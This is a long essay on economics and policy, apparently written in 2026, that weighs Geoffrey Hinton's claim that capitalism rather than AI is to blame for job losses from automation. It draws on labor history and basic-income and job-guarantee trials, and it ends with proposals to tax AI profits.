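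German labor law makes dismissals costly, and elected works councils represent employees inside firms. Both probably helped protect workers. But Germany also builds many robots itself and had an export boom for part of this period, so its institutions can't be the whole explanation. Labor's share of income still fell in the regions with the most robots. Germany's institutions seem to have protected many workers from automation without giving them an equal share of the gains, and the young people who weren't hired got little protection.

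### Britain's long wait

Both sides of this argument cite the Industrial Revolution. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen estimated that British output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent. Historians still dispute the early figures, and Gregory Clark estimated faster wage growth than Allen did.

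Defenders of markets emphasize the later period. Mises Wire's *The Robot Won’t Take Your Job. The Government Might* grants that the Luddites, the textile workers who smashed machines in 1812, were right about the disruption. It argues that they were wrong to think the work was gone for good, because it moved to factories, railways and industries that nobody could yet imagine. The article isn't a reply to Hinton, but if capitalism makes automation impoverish most people, as he argues, it is hard to explain why British workers were so much better off in 1900 than in 1800.

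*Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that prosperity in Britain became more widely shared around 1850, when a weaver who was 20 in 1806 would have been 64. The real wages of handloom weavers, who worked at home, more than halved between 1806 and 1820, according to the paper. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832, and the law did not let workers bargain collectively. When perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester in August 1819 to demand political reform, the authorities broke up the meeting by force.

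Their history of cotton also contains evidence against putting all the blame on the system. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and only about 300 by 1795. Cheap yarn created so much demand for weaving that many former spinners became weavers and did well for about twenty years. Then power looms began to spread, and the weavers had no comparable work to move into. Britain had much the same owners, laws and Parliament in both cases, but the machines had different effects on the demand for other work.

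Power looms weren't the whole cause either. Britain had only about 14,000 of them in 1820, compared with more than 200,000 handloom weavers, so war, the slump after it, and an influx of workers into an easily learned trade probably caused much of the early fall in pay.

It is just as hard to say why wages eventually rose. Acemoglu and Johnson credit workers' growing power and new kinds of work, which became widespread after about 1850. But few working men could vote until 1867, and pay was already rising by then. Allen gives a less political explanation, in which new machinery made capital scarce and profits high, owners invested those profits, and wages caught up once there was enough capital. He considers the rise in inequality intrinsic to that kind of growth. If he is right, better laws might have limited the rise but probably couldn't have prevented it.

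Countries without capitalism automated too. Soviet planners were enthusiastic about machinery, and Soviet factories kept far more workers than they needed, so there was almost no open unemployment. But Angus Maddison estimated that Soviet output per person in 1990 was about 30 percent of the American level. The Soviet example supports Hinton's view that the same machines can have very different effects on jobs, but it gives no reason to think that abolishing private ownership makes most people richer.

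### Machines that people choose to build

Hinton treats AI as one thing that different societies might use well or badly. Acemoglu and Johnson reject this in their book *Power and Progress* (2023). They argue that people choose the direction of technology, and that those with the most power have the most say. In the article on cotton, they argue that workers share in the gains only if the technology creates new tasks for people or leads to enough hiring elsewhere, and if workers have enough power to claim a share. On this view, the imaginary country's table needs separate rows for different kinds of AI, since an AI that replaces nurses and one that lets nurses do some of a doctor's work would have different effects under the same laws.

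Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics, a job that about 161,000 Americans held in 2024 at median pay of $79,000. Both tools would help an airline repair planes reliably and cheaply. The first has cameras and sensors on a hard hat and guides the wearer so thoroughly that "any kid with a screwdriver" could do the job, which would make the mechanics' training worthless. The second would make that training more valuable, because it analyzes a trained mechanic's photographs and notes, suggests tests and fills in the paperwork, but leaves the judgment to the mechanic.

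They blame both incentives and ideology for companies mostly building the first kind. Leading firms expect to earn more from replacing expertise than from extending it, which is close to what Hinton says about competition for profit. But they also think computer scientists are captivated by a vision whose highest goal is machines that outdo people at everything. Researchers could hold that ambition under any economic system, and many held it in universities before there was much money in AI.

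The economist Joshua Gans was "very much annoyed" by this paper. He also wants more equal outcomes, but he doubts that anyone knows what pro-worker AI is. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) takes up his criticism and argues that technology's effects on jobs are unpredictable and come from millions of business decisions, not from a plan made in Washington. The history of cotton supports this point, since spinning machines created work for weavers even though nobody designed them to do so.

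Another difficulty is that the same general-purpose model could run both aircraft tools. If the mechanic's assistant keeps improving, the airline may one day find that its least experienced mechanics do as well with it as its best, and stop paying for experience. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that replacing people requires nearly flawless performance, while an assistant can be useful despite its mistakes. That is true, but it protects mechanics only as long as AI keeps making mistakes that they can catch. So developers can choose the direction of technology, but their choice may not last.

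Acemoglu also objects to the word "capitalism", though he wasn't talking about Hinton. "I find all of this discussion of capitalism so brainless," he told Fortune in June 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*). He later explained that by "brainless" he meant speculative, not stupid. He objects that the word suggests a single model covering Sweden, Egypt, Honduras and the United States. All four have markets, he says, "but so did the Soviet Union," and their economies have nothing else in common. He prefers to ask whether a country's institutions are *inclusive*, meaning that they let most people take part and reward innovation, or *extractive*, meaning that they concentrate power and take value from everyone else.

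He exaggerates, since private owners do control most large firms in Sweden and the United States. But he is right that people can't work out what to change from the phrase "the capitalist system", as they can from "monopoly" or "no right to bargain". His own diagnosis still has a lot in common with Hinton's. He blames both the institutions and the technology, and thinks people should be discussing the "enormous increase" in corporate power as well as AI's part in displacing workers and making incomes less equal.

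### Who has answered Hinton

Few economists, if any, seem to have replied by name to Hinton's remark about capitalism. The best-known direct reply on economics came from Yann LeCun, who is not an economist either, and was about jobs. "I love Geoff," LeCun (2026) wrote on X on April 20, but he said that Hinton understood the labor market "even less than Dario [Amodei]". He told people to listen to economists such as Philippe Aghion, Acemoglu, Erik Brynjolfsson, Andrew McAfee and David Autor. Of these, Acemoglu and Autor doubt that AI will replace people everywhere but agree with Hinton that firms have too much incentive to try.

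Some socialists have also responded to Hinton on the Socialist Party of Great Britain's online forum, speaking for themselves and not for the party. In *AI and jobs*, a contributor called robbo203 quoted Hinton's September remark and asked whether anyone really believed that capitalism would commit "Harakiri", since workers without jobs could not buy what companies were selling. Another contributor, Roberto, wrote that Hinton was right to blame the economic system, but that "Capitalism cannot abolish labour without abolishing itself."

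The economist Branko Milanovic makes a more careful version of this argument in *Artificial intelligence and future of capitalism*, without mentioning Hinton. In Marx's theory, profit comes from workers' labor, so a fully automated economy would have none. Milanovic argues that profits would also vanish in mainstream theory, because companies would lack customers. Capitalism could survive only if governments redistributed a great deal of income, or if work that people do better than machines, such as nursing or cooking, grew enough. As one of his readers objected, this overlooks Kalecki's point that owners' own spending can keep profits up.

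Other socialists reached Hinton's conclusion before he did. Jacobin's *The Problem With AI Is the Problem With Capitalism* (2023) argues that without capitalism, AI could free people from drudgery. It gives the example of the more than 300,000 paralegals in America, arguing that nobody would want to spend all day writing legal documents if a computer could do it, but people who depend on that work for their income can't welcome the computer. Walter (2026), in *The problem is not AI*, says that people who condemn language models are repeating the Luddites' mistake, citing the passage from *Capital* described earlier.

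Hinton's remark leaves out people who keep their jobs. The American socialist group Reform & Revolution (2026) points out that AI harms them too, because employers expect them to work faster and do more at once. The group also says that AI will *always* have these effects under capitalism, but the German factories and the growing number of radiologists make that hard to believe.

The Marxist economist Richard Wolff traces the trouble to employers' control over new technology. In *Artificial Intelligence*, he writes that employers choose when and how to install it and employees have no say. He would replace the employer with worker cooperatives, though these could still lose income to conventional rivals, as the imaginary bookkeeping cooperative did.

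There is also a socialist objection to clearing AI of blame. In a discussion on the Substack page of jodi7768, one participant argues that hopes for AI under socialism should not keep the left from opposing AI now, because most Americans dislike the technology and the hundreds of billions of dollars going into it could be spent on other things. Common ownership, on this view, would include the right to decide against building AI. The participant therefore rejects the assumption that AI is coming anyway and that people can choose only the institutions around it.

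### When nobody needs the workers

Hinton's premise also requires that people be able to change institutions in time. Americans have done so before. The richest 1 percent received about 20 percent of national income in the late 1920s and about 10 percent in the 1970s, and the country remained capitalist. That decline took the Depression, a world war, new labor laws and much higher taxes. Factories also could not run without workers then, so workers could stop production by striking.

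Sufficiently capable AI might remove that advantage. In a private letter of June 1821, which Acemoglu and Johnson quote, Ricardo wrote that employers would have no use for workers if machines could do all the work that workers did. His argument applies whoever owns the machines, because a state planner would also have no reason to fear a strike by workers it didn't need.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend this to politics in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that governments and economies serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and may stop serving them as AI takes over those roles. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, the writer and lawyer Matthew Butterick similarly calls AI "inherently political". He expects it to concentrate capital and erode democracy even if it works as its makers intend and raises living standards for a while.

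Oil-producing countries offer a partial test, because their governments can raise money without much help from most of the population. In Equatorial Guinea, the ruling family became very rich while most people stayed poor. Norway was already a stable democracy with strong unions when it found oil, and it shared the benefits widely. So institutions can survive the temptation to hoard the wealth if they are strong beforehand. But Norway still needs its citizens' work and taxes, and it might not need them in the world Hinton fears.

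"The capitalist system" is therefore a better answer to what to change now than to what would be at fault later. While employers still need workers, workers can use their votes and labor to demand a share. If AI takes away that leverage before they succeed, they may no longer be able to change the institutions, and the technology would then be a large part of the reason.

### The people who build it

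Blaming the system can also look like an excuse for the people who make AI. Software can't be at fault in the way a person can, so saying that AI isn't to blame leaves open whether its builders are. Hinton is an obvious person to ask, since the headline of Al-Sibai's article, *Godfather of AI Says His Creation Is About to Unleash Massive Unemployment*, calls the technology his creation.

Hinton rejects that description. "If I hadn't been around, things might have been delayed a week or two," he says in a December 2025 interview, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025). He distinguishes guilty regret, which people feel when they knew at the time that they were doing wrong, from regret in hindsight. He says he has only the second kind, because he expected AI to be mainly good and wasn't very aware of the risks. He would do the same again with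 the same knowledge.

A delay of a week or two is hard to believe. In the same interview, he says that perhaps a hundred people in the world were working on these ideas 20 or 40 years ago. In a field that small, losing one of its leading figures and the students he trained would probably have delayed the work by longer. But he is right that others were close. Several researchers worked out versions of backpropagation independently, some of them before his 1986 paper. Even a five-year delay would have done little for workers unless governments had used the time to change the rules.

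The argument that somebody else would have done it is a limited defense. A getaway driver isn't innocent because the gang had another driver ready. If the argument excused everybody who made it, managers who replace their workers under pressure from rivals could use it too, as could the investors who demand it, and nobody would be to blame for the harm. Hinton's better defense is that he didn't foresee the harm. People who build AI today can't say the same, partly because he has been warning them about it for years.

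Hinton tells Zhao that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg are "just irresponsible", while the leaders of other companies know the risks and would like to reduce them but are in a very difficult position. Asked whether a handful of companies might become a technological dictatorship, he again says, "I don't think it's AI's fault." This time he blames the political system, because President Trump penalizes companies that don't do what he wants. In September, by contrast, he had complained that owners had too much freedom.

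Acemoglu thinks the builders have more power than this suggests. If the talented people who go into technology tried to make AI that complements human workers, he says in Chicago Booth Review's *Can Liberalism Survive This Kind of Capitalism?*, "most of that battle would be won already." That is optimistic, since those people also need investors and customers, who may prefer tools that cut payroll. But the best AI researchers can choose among employers, and many could found their own companies, so they have more choice about what to build than a call-center worker has about being replaced by it. Hinton seems to accept some of this, because he encourages very good young researchers to work on AI safety, which would make little sense if their choices didn't matter.

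## Universal basic income and the dignity of work

If the people who gain from AI aren't made to compensate those who lose, the government could compensate them by sending everyone money. In May 2024, Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that he had advised people in Downing Street, the British prime minister's office, "that universal basic income was a good idea". According to the BBC's *We’ll need universal basic income*, he expected AI to make the country richer but thought that the rich would collect the gains and the workers it displaced would get nothing.

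Common Wealth Canada's *Will AI cause massive job losses?* (2025) quotes more of the interview. Hinton said it would be great if people shared the wealth equally, but "in the systems we live in" the rich would get it. So he was already partly blaming the system sixteen months before he named capitalism. He added, "I certainly believe in universal basic income."

He also argued for a universal basic income (UBI) in a public conversation with the journalist Nicholas Thompson, summarized in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)*. He did so again after winning the Nobel Prize that October, according to Farouk's *Nobel Winner and Godfather of AI* (2024).

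Hinton voiced his reservation in June 2025 on the podcast The Diary of a CEO. After he said it wasn't obvious what to do if AI took over most jobs, the host, Steven Bartlett, suggested a UBI. According to The Singju Post's (2025) transcript, Hinton called this "a good start" and said it "stops people starving". But he said that for many people dignity is "tied up with their job", and that giving them the same money "just to sit around" would damage their dignity.

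Three months later, Hinton said in the Financial Times that a UBI "won't deal with human dignity", in response to an idea associated with Sam Altman of OpenAI. Ma wrote that Hinton had "dismissed" the idea, and MITSMR Middle East's *AI is Going to Create Massive Unemployment, Warns AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton* says he dismissed it as a solution. Both overstate the change in his position. He was describing a limit of UBI, not opposing it, and he had said nearly the same thing in June, when he still called it a good start.

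Hinton seems to have become less enthusiastic about a UBI. In his published remarks from 2024, he recommended one without mentioning dignity, but both times he discussed it in 2025, he brought up its limits. He doesn't appear to have said anything new about it in 2026, although he talked a good deal about unemployment that year. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* lists him among the supporters of a UBI, which is fair if one adds that he thinks it isn't enough.

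Altman has also come to think that a UBI is not enough. Hinton objects that cash doesn't give people anything to do, but Altman's concern is that it gives them no stake in the growth of AI. He has supported a UBI since 2016 and helped fund the largest American trial of regular cash payments. In May 2024 he asked whether "universal basic compute" might be better, with everyone getting a share of a future AI model's computing power to use, sell or give away. TechSpot doubted that many people would choose this over money. Quartz's *AI is coming for our jobs* reports that Altman was still "kind of excited" about a UBI in July 2025. By May 2026, according to Knight's *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (2026), he no longer believed that fixed cash payments alone could handle the changes AI would bring, and he wanted people to own part of what it produces.

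### What $1,000 a month would cost

Under a UBI, the government pays every adult the same amount at regular intervals. Recipients don't have to prove that they are poor or looking for work, and they keep the payment if they take a job. Unemployment insurance pays only people who have lost a job, and usually only for a limited time. It doesn't help graduates who have not yet been hired, and so far they seem to be among the young people who have lost the most from AI.

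The United States has about 270 million adults, so paying each of them $1,000 a month would cost about $3.24 trillion a year. That is nearly 10 percent of gross domestic product, which was running at about $33 trillion a year in the third quarter of 2026. It is also about twice what the government spends on Social Security and nearly three-quarters of all corporate profits before tax.

This figure exaggerates the burden, because many people would pay for their own UBI. Suppose the government raised the money with a flat 12 percent tax on all personal income, which totals about $27 trillion a year.

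| Income from other sources | Extra tax | Basic income | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $12,000 | +$12,000 |
| $40,000 | $4,800 | $12,000 | +$7,200 |
| $100,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 |
| $300,000 | $36,000 | $12,000 | −$24,000 |

The person on $100,000 pays $12,000 and gets it back, which enlarges the government's budget but costs nobody anything. In practice the rate would have to be well above 12 percent, because personal income includes things the government taxes lightly or not at all, such as employers' contributions to health insurance. If AI moved income from wages to profits that companies keep, a tax on personal income would also miss some of it.

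The government could save money by abolishing other benefits, but that can hurt the people who need help most. A disabled American with no other income can get up to $994 a month in Supplemental Security Income in 2026. Replacing that with a UBI of $1,000 a month would leave this person $6 a month better off, while a healthy software engineer with no children would gain the full $1,000 before tax.

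A basic income of $12,000 a year is below the poverty line for one person, which is about $16,000. An aircraft mechanic who lost a job paying $79,000 would get back 15 percent of the old salary. Paying every adult $79,000 would cost about $21 trillion, or nearly two-thirds of today's GDP. If AI doubled GDP, the same payment would cost about a third of it, so the "universal high income" that Elon Musk promises depends on enormous growth first. For now, the United States could afford roughly what Hinton describes, a payment that "stops people starving."

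The payments would also go mostly to people who still had their jobs. If AI displaced 15 million Americans over ten years, as the Goldman Sachs economist quoted earlier expects, the government could pay each of them $40,000 a year for $600 billion, less than a fifth of the cost of the UBI. For job losses on that scale, generous unemployment benefits would help displaced workers more for less money. A UBI makes more sense if most people lose their work, or if officials can't tell who has lost out because of AI.

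### Income without ownership

A UBI would address only part of Hinton's complaint about capitalism. It would share the gains from AI more widely, but private owners would keep their companies, and competition would still push those companies to replace staff.

"Capitalism's done very well for us," Hinton told Bartlett, adding that it needs to be very well regulated, so that companies can make money only by doing things that are good for people. Quartz reports that when an interviewer asked how to distribute AI's gains evenly, he gave a one-word answer, "Socialism." The two remarks are consistent if he means private business with strict rules and high taxes. A UBI would also be easiest to imagine in that kind of economy.

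The September quotation doesn't specify whose profits would grow. On the podcast, Hinton said he expected both the company supplying the AI and the company using it to be better off, and the people it replaced to be worse off. In the example of the insurance company that saved $3 million on wages, the insurer gained $2 million in profit and its software supplier gained $1 million in revenue. If the government took half of each, it could hand out $1.5 million. The workers, who lost $3 million as a group, would get back at most half of it, and far less with a UBI, because the money would be divided among everyone in the country.

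In May 2024, the British station Share Radio replied to Hinton in *Putin said some years ago that whoever controls AI controls the world*. It objected that a universal basic income would condemn many people to "heavyweight welfare subservience" and leave a few to enjoy or control the wealth that AI creates.

"Subservience" seems the wrong word for a payment that comes with no conditions. Unemployed people who have to account for their job searches to an official are in a much more subservient position. But people who live on a government payment do depend on the politicians who set it, and the payment can lose value even if it isn't cut. If a government froze it at $1,000 while prices rose by 3 percent a year, after ten years it would buy only what $744 buys today. Hinton worries that the owners of AI companies have influence over the government.

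Voters could resist this. American politicians have mostly left Social Security benefits alone for decades, largely because tens of millions of people receive them and vote. A payment that went to every adult would have even more defenders. But they would have less leverage than earlier generations if employers and the government no longer needed their work. This is the main reason some people would rather give everyone a share of the assets, through universal basic capital or a public wealth fund.

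### What happened when people got $1,000 a month

The trial that Altman helped to fund tested payments of $1,000 a month, the amount used above. OpenResearch, a nonprofit, recruited 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 with low or moderate incomes in Texas and Illinois. It randomly chose 1,000 of them to receive the $1,000 payments for three years, starting in late 2020, and gave the other 2,000 $50 a month for comparison. The payment wasn't universal, because the trial excluded people with higher incomes.

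In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Eva Vivalt and colleagues found that people who received $1,000 a month worked slightly less than a comparison group. The share with a job or looking for one was 2 percentage points lower, and they worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week. Excluding the payments, their income was about $1,500 a year lower, but the payments were much larger than that loss. They mostly used the extra time for leisure, and they didn't find better jobs.

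In *Does Income Affect Health?* (2024), Sarah Miller and colleagues reported that the larger payments reduced stress and mental distress in the first year, but that the effect had disappeared by the second. The money also helped recipients spend more on food and rent, and give more to friends and relatives.

In a German trial, the charity Mein Grundeinkommen, which campaigns for a basic income, gave 122 people who lived alone €1,200 a month for three years. The German Institute for Economic Research helped evaluate the results, which were published in April 2025. Recipients kept working about 40 hours a week, like the comparison group, and reported better mental health and greater satisfaction with their lives. But the trial was too small to rule out a fall in work as small as the one in Texas and Illinois.

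On the whole, these trials count against the fear that people will stop working if the government gives them money. But Hinton forecasts that people will stop working because nobody will hire them, in which case it hardly matters whether a UBI makes them slightly less eager to work. His objection is about whether money can make up for losing a job, but nearly all the people in these trials either had a job or could look for one when jobs were plentiful.

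The payments were also temporary. A 30-year-old who leaves a career for three years of payments has to find another job at 33, so most people would be wise to stay. Permanent payments might lead more people to quit, but they might also do more for people's peace of mind. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw and found that people who had won large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives than similar players who had not. The gains in happiness and mental health were smaller.

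The charity GiveDirectly is running a much longer trial in Kenya, where it promised every adult in 44 villages about 75 cents a day for twelve years. After the first two years, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues (2023) found no overall fall in work, though many people left paid employment to run small businesses. This is good evidence about the effects of a long-term promise in a poor farming area, where people have ideas for businesses but can't afford to start them, and weaker evidence about an American town where AI has replaced office workers and could run the small businesses too.

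A cash trial also leaves the rest of society unchanged. When 1,000 people scattered across two states get money, their landlords don't raise the rent because of it, no one pays a new tax, and their neighbors still go to work. If AI ended most jobs, people without work would live among others without work. No cash trial has tested whether that would make joblessness easier or harder to bear.

### Paid to work, or just paid

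An experiment in Bangladesh comes closer to Hinton's concern. For *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Reshmaan Hussam, Erin Kelley, Gregory Lane and Fatima Zahra randomly divided 745 Rohingya refugees from Myanmar into three groups. The refugees live in camps where they have very few chances to earn money. One group did simple paid survey work for about two months, another received roughly the same money each week without working, and the third got neither.

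The work improved people's psychological well-being substantially more than cash alone, which didn't measurably improve it even though each weekly payment was more than twice what people typically had in savings. When the researchers offered the workers the chance to keep working temporarily without pay, 66 percent preferred that to receiving cash for doing nothing.

This is the best experimental support for Hinton's claim, since it holds the money roughly constant and changes only whether people work for it. But the benefits were concentrated among men and may depend on conditions in the camp. For people who have spent years with almost nothing to do, a few hours of survey work can be the most interesting part of the week. An American who loses a call center job would have more ways to fill the time.

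The 66 percent also complicate Hinton's point. If people will do the work without pay, they value something other than the wage, and a job may not be the only way to provide it.

### The village where everyone lost their jobs

*Marienthal* (1933), by Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel, is the classic study of joblessness. They and a team of researchers went to Marienthal, an Austrian village near Vienna whose textile factory had closed around 1930. In about three-quarters of the village's 478 families, nobody had a job.

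The number of books lent by the workers' library fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, even though people had so much free time and the library had stopped charging for loans. The researchers timed men from a window and noted that they walked slowly and kept stopping. When the researchers asked men to record what they did each hour, many could account for very little of the day. Most of the families had become what the researchers called resigned, looking after their homes and children but no longer making plans.

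Marienthal sounds like the world Hinton fears, but its people were also extremely poor. Unemployment relief was a fraction of their old wages, and it ran out, leaving some families with nothing. The researchers sorted families by their state of mind and compared their incomes. Families they described as unbroken had an average of 34 schillings a month per adult (counting each child as a fraction of an adult), resigned families had 30, those in despair 25 and the apathetic 19. Nearly all of them had lost the same work, and the ones with more money were coping better.

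The comparison doesn't show that money made the difference, since a family that was coping well might also have managed its affairs better. But it is a good reason not to treat Marienthal as evidence that a UBI would fail. The villagers also risked losing their relief if they earned anything on the side, which discouraged them from working, whereas people keep a UBI whatever they earn.

### Dignity without a job

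"Dignity" covers several things that a job may provide. Jahoda argued that besides pay, employment gives people daily structure, regular contact with people outside the family, a shared purpose, status and a reason to be active. A UBI provides none of these directly, but not every job provides them, and people can also find them outside employment.

The women of Marienthal had also lost their factory wages, but they still had households to run on very little money. Jahoda and her colleagues wrote that the women were unpaid but not strictly unemployed. Their days kept a structure that their husbands' days had lost. Even so, many said they wanted to go back to the factory, and not only for the money.

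Retirement is probably the strongest evidence that people can be content without paid work. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) found that unemployed Germans became considerably more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement. They still had no job, but nobody expected them to have one any more. The researchers argue that unemployed people suffer partly because they are failing to live up to a social norm, and that retirement releases them from it.

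If that is right, mass unemployment might hurt each jobless person less than unemployment does today, because being jobless would no longer be unusual. Andrew Clark (2003) found some support for this in Britain, where unemployed men were less unhappy in regions with more unemployment. But in Marienthal almost everyone was out of work and most people were still resigned, which is a reason not to rely too much on this effect.

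Hinton himself has kept his dignity without a job. Ma quotes him as saying he retired from Google partly because there was "a lot of stuff on Netflix" he hadn't watched, and he now says his main mission is to warn people about AI. But he is a Nobel laureate who can look back on fifty years of respected work, and journalists still call him. A 22-year-old who has never had a job and doesn't expect to get one has no such work to look back on and no such attention.

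Farouk's reply to Hinton draws on the French philosopher André Gorz, who wanted people to depend less on paid work for their sense of themselves. She would combine a UBI with a change in how people find fulfillment. There is precedent, since European aristocrats once thought it undignified to work for money, but they also had land, servants and a high place in society. Jobless people on $1,000 a month would have to build a respected way of life with much less, and that could take a generation or two, which is too long for a paralegal who loses a job to AI at 50.

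Bernie Sanders, who has campaigned with Hinton on this subject, is more skeptical of such replies. Fore quotes him as writing that work is "an integral part of being human" and that the great majority of people want to contribute to their communities. But people can contribute without a job, for example by looking after a disabled parent or coaching a children's soccer team, and a UBI would make it easier to afford the time. It's harder to say whether people would do such things if they had nothing else to do. The men of Marienthal had the time, but their political clubs and sports teams lost members.

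People may not need a full-time job to get most of the psychological benefit of work. Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues (2019) used surveys of more than 70,000 people in Britain and found that moving from unemployment into paid work was associated with better mental health, but that working more than about eight hours a week brought no further gain. People in better mental health may find it easier to get work, which would exaggerate the benefit, and today's part-timers live in a society where part-time work counts as having a job. Still, the finding suggests that if AI left only a fifth as much work, sharing it out could do more for people's well-being than letting a fifth of them keep working full time.

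Hinton told Bartlett about his niece, who answers letters of complaint to a health service. A chatbot has cut the time she needs for each letter from 25 minutes to five, so, he said, her employer needs a fifth as many people like her. If the office had five such employees, one would usually keep a full-time job and four would leave. With a UBI, the four would have something to live on. If all five stayed for a day a week instead, they would also keep their colleagues and a reason to get up that day. But they would earn a fifth of their old pay, so they would need the UBI just as much, and few companies under competitive pressure would choose to train and supervise five people to do one person's work.

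### A job for anyone who wants one

A *job guarantee* deals with Hinton's objection more directly. The government offers a paid job to anyone who wants one and can't find one elsewhere, usually at a fixed wage, in work such as care, repairs or looking after parks. The economist Pavlina Tcherneva, one of its best-known advocates, sets out the proposal in *The Case for a Job Guarantee* (2020).

In October 2020 the Austrian employment service began trying this in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that now includes Marienthal. It offered every long-term unemployed resident a job, which they were free to decline. The work included renovating furniture, gardening and working for the town, and participants could also suggest jobs of their own.

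Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner (2023) evaluated the program in *Employing the Unemployed of Marienthal*. They randomly assigned people to start earlier or later and also compared them with similar people in other towns. Participants had higher incomes and felt more secure. They also had more structure in their days, more social contact and a stronger sense that others valued them, which is largely what Jahoda had found missing in the same place. Their physical health didn't improve. Only a few dozen people took part in the early stages, and most had struggled for years to find work in an economy where others had jobs, so the results are weak evidence of how such a program would affect millions of laid-off accountants.

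A job guarantee is cheap if few people need it. If each job cost $50,000 a year, including supervision and materials, a guarantee for 15 million displaced Americans would cost $750 billion, or about 2.3 percent of GDP, and the country would get some useful work in return. For 80 million people, about half of all American workers, it would cost $4 trillion, more than the UBI, and the government would have to come up with 80 million jobs.

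A government that guaranteed jobs might eventually struggle to find any that AI and robots couldn't do better. Some people would recognize a job that exists only to keep them busy, and find it more humiliating than a check. But that may depend on the job. Chess players still study and compete, though no human has beaten the best programs for years, and an old man in a nursing home may prefer a visit from a person to one from a machine, even if the machine tells better jokes.

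The two policies could also work together. A UBI would support people who can't work or would rather do something unpaid, and the job guarantee would serve those who, as Hinton says many do, get their sense of worth from work. The UBI could come first, which fits Hinton's description of it as a "start". A government can begin sending checks within weeks, as the United States did in the spring of 2020, while organizing millions of worthwhile jobs takes years.

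## Proposals to tax AI or share its ownership

Hinton has said very little about how to change who owns AI or who keeps the profits. He supports a UBI but doesn't appear to have proposed a specific tax, a public fund or a way of dividing up the companies. His dislike of private ownership of the "means of computation" suggests he would like ownership to change, but not how. In Fore's account of Hinton's discussion with Bernie Sanders, Hinton forecasts mass unemployment but makes no proposal about ownership.

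Hinton has more to say about regulation. In February 2026 he told a Canadian Senate committee that Canada should join other medium-sized countries in forcing American technology companies to accept regulation, according to The Wire Report's *‘Godfather of AI’ says Canada must align with medium-sized countries* (2026). Later that year he told a conference in Geneva that huge investments were going into convincing the public that regulation slows progress, Black Belt News Network reports. But a company could pass every safety test he wants and still use its AI to replace a call center's staff. Other people have worked out remedies for the inequality he predicts.

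### Taxing profits

Governments could start by raising taxes they already collect. American corporate profits are running at $4.42 trillion a year, so raising the federal corporate tax rate from 21 to 28 percent would bring in at most $309 billion, or about $1,150 for each of the country's 270 million adults. The actual amount would be much lower, because the profit figure includes many businesses that don't pay the corporate tax. Shareholders would pay most of the tax at first, though workers and customers could eventually pay part of it if companies invested less.

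A higher capital gains tax would tax shareholders directly, but only when they sell. A founder whose shares rise by $10 billion owes nothing on the gain while he keeps them, and he can borrow against them to fund his spending. If he still holds them when he dies, nobody ever pays capital gains tax on that rise.

In *Public finance in the age of AI*, the economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026) divide the return on capital into two parts. Suppose a company will spend $100 million on a data center only if it expects to earn at least $8 million a year. That $8 million is the *normal return*. If the data center earns $20 million because nobody else can offer the same service, the other $12 million is *rent*, which to economists means income beyond what was needed to get the data center built. A tax on half the rent would leave the company $14 million, so it would still build. A tax on half of all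 profit would leave it $10 million, which is also enough. But under that tax the company would not build a second $100 million data center that could earn only $10 million, because it would keep just $5 million.

A *cash-flow tax* can in theory tax only the rent. The company deducts the whole cost of an investment when it spends the money, but it can't deduct interest. At a rate of 25 percent, it saves $25 million in tax on the $100 million data center and later pays the government a quarter of what the center brings in. Because the government bears the same share of the cost as it takes of the proceeds, an investment that was just worth making before the tax remains so. Korinek and Lockwood see two difficulties. The government would have to treat losses like gains, which means paying companies that lose money. And a high return may only be the reward for a risky investment that paid off.

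They would use taxes on the normal return only as a supplement, and they expect taxes on pay to stop raising enough revenue. A 30 percent tax on pay raises 18 percent of national income if workers receive 60 percent of it, but only 3 percent if they receive 10 percent. They would replace it mainly with a tax on consumption and return the revenue to everyone in equal payments. If the tax were 20 percent and the payment $10,000, a person who spent $20,000 a year before tax would pay $4,000 and come out $6,000 ahead. Someone who spent $1 million would pay $200,000.

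A consumption tax does less to address Hinton's complaint than these figures suggest. An owner who spends little and reinvests the rest pays little tax while his fortune and influence grow. Korinek and Lockwood mainly ask how to raise money without discouraging investment, and a person can accept their answer and still think that too few people control the companies.

### Taxing AI itself

Many people would rather tax AI. In May 2025 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, suggested a "token tax" in an interview with Axios, according to the blog post *UBI* (2025). Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies often bill by the token. The rate he suggested was about 3 percent of the revenue from using a model. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so at that pace the tax would collect about $2 billion a year from the company, or $7.50 for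 each American adult. A token tax would need a far higher rate or a far larger industry to raise much money.

Bill Gates has also proposed taxing robots and AI tokens. Jensen Huang, who doesn't expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, replied that he was "in favor of taxes" but not this one (Pringle, 2026, *'I'm in favor of taxes,' says Nvidia's Jensen Huang*). By November Gates was arguing for higher taxes on billionaires. He said the main responsibility for dealing with inequality "will always rest with governments" (Pringle, 2026, *Bill Gates believes a billionaire's tax is the only option*).

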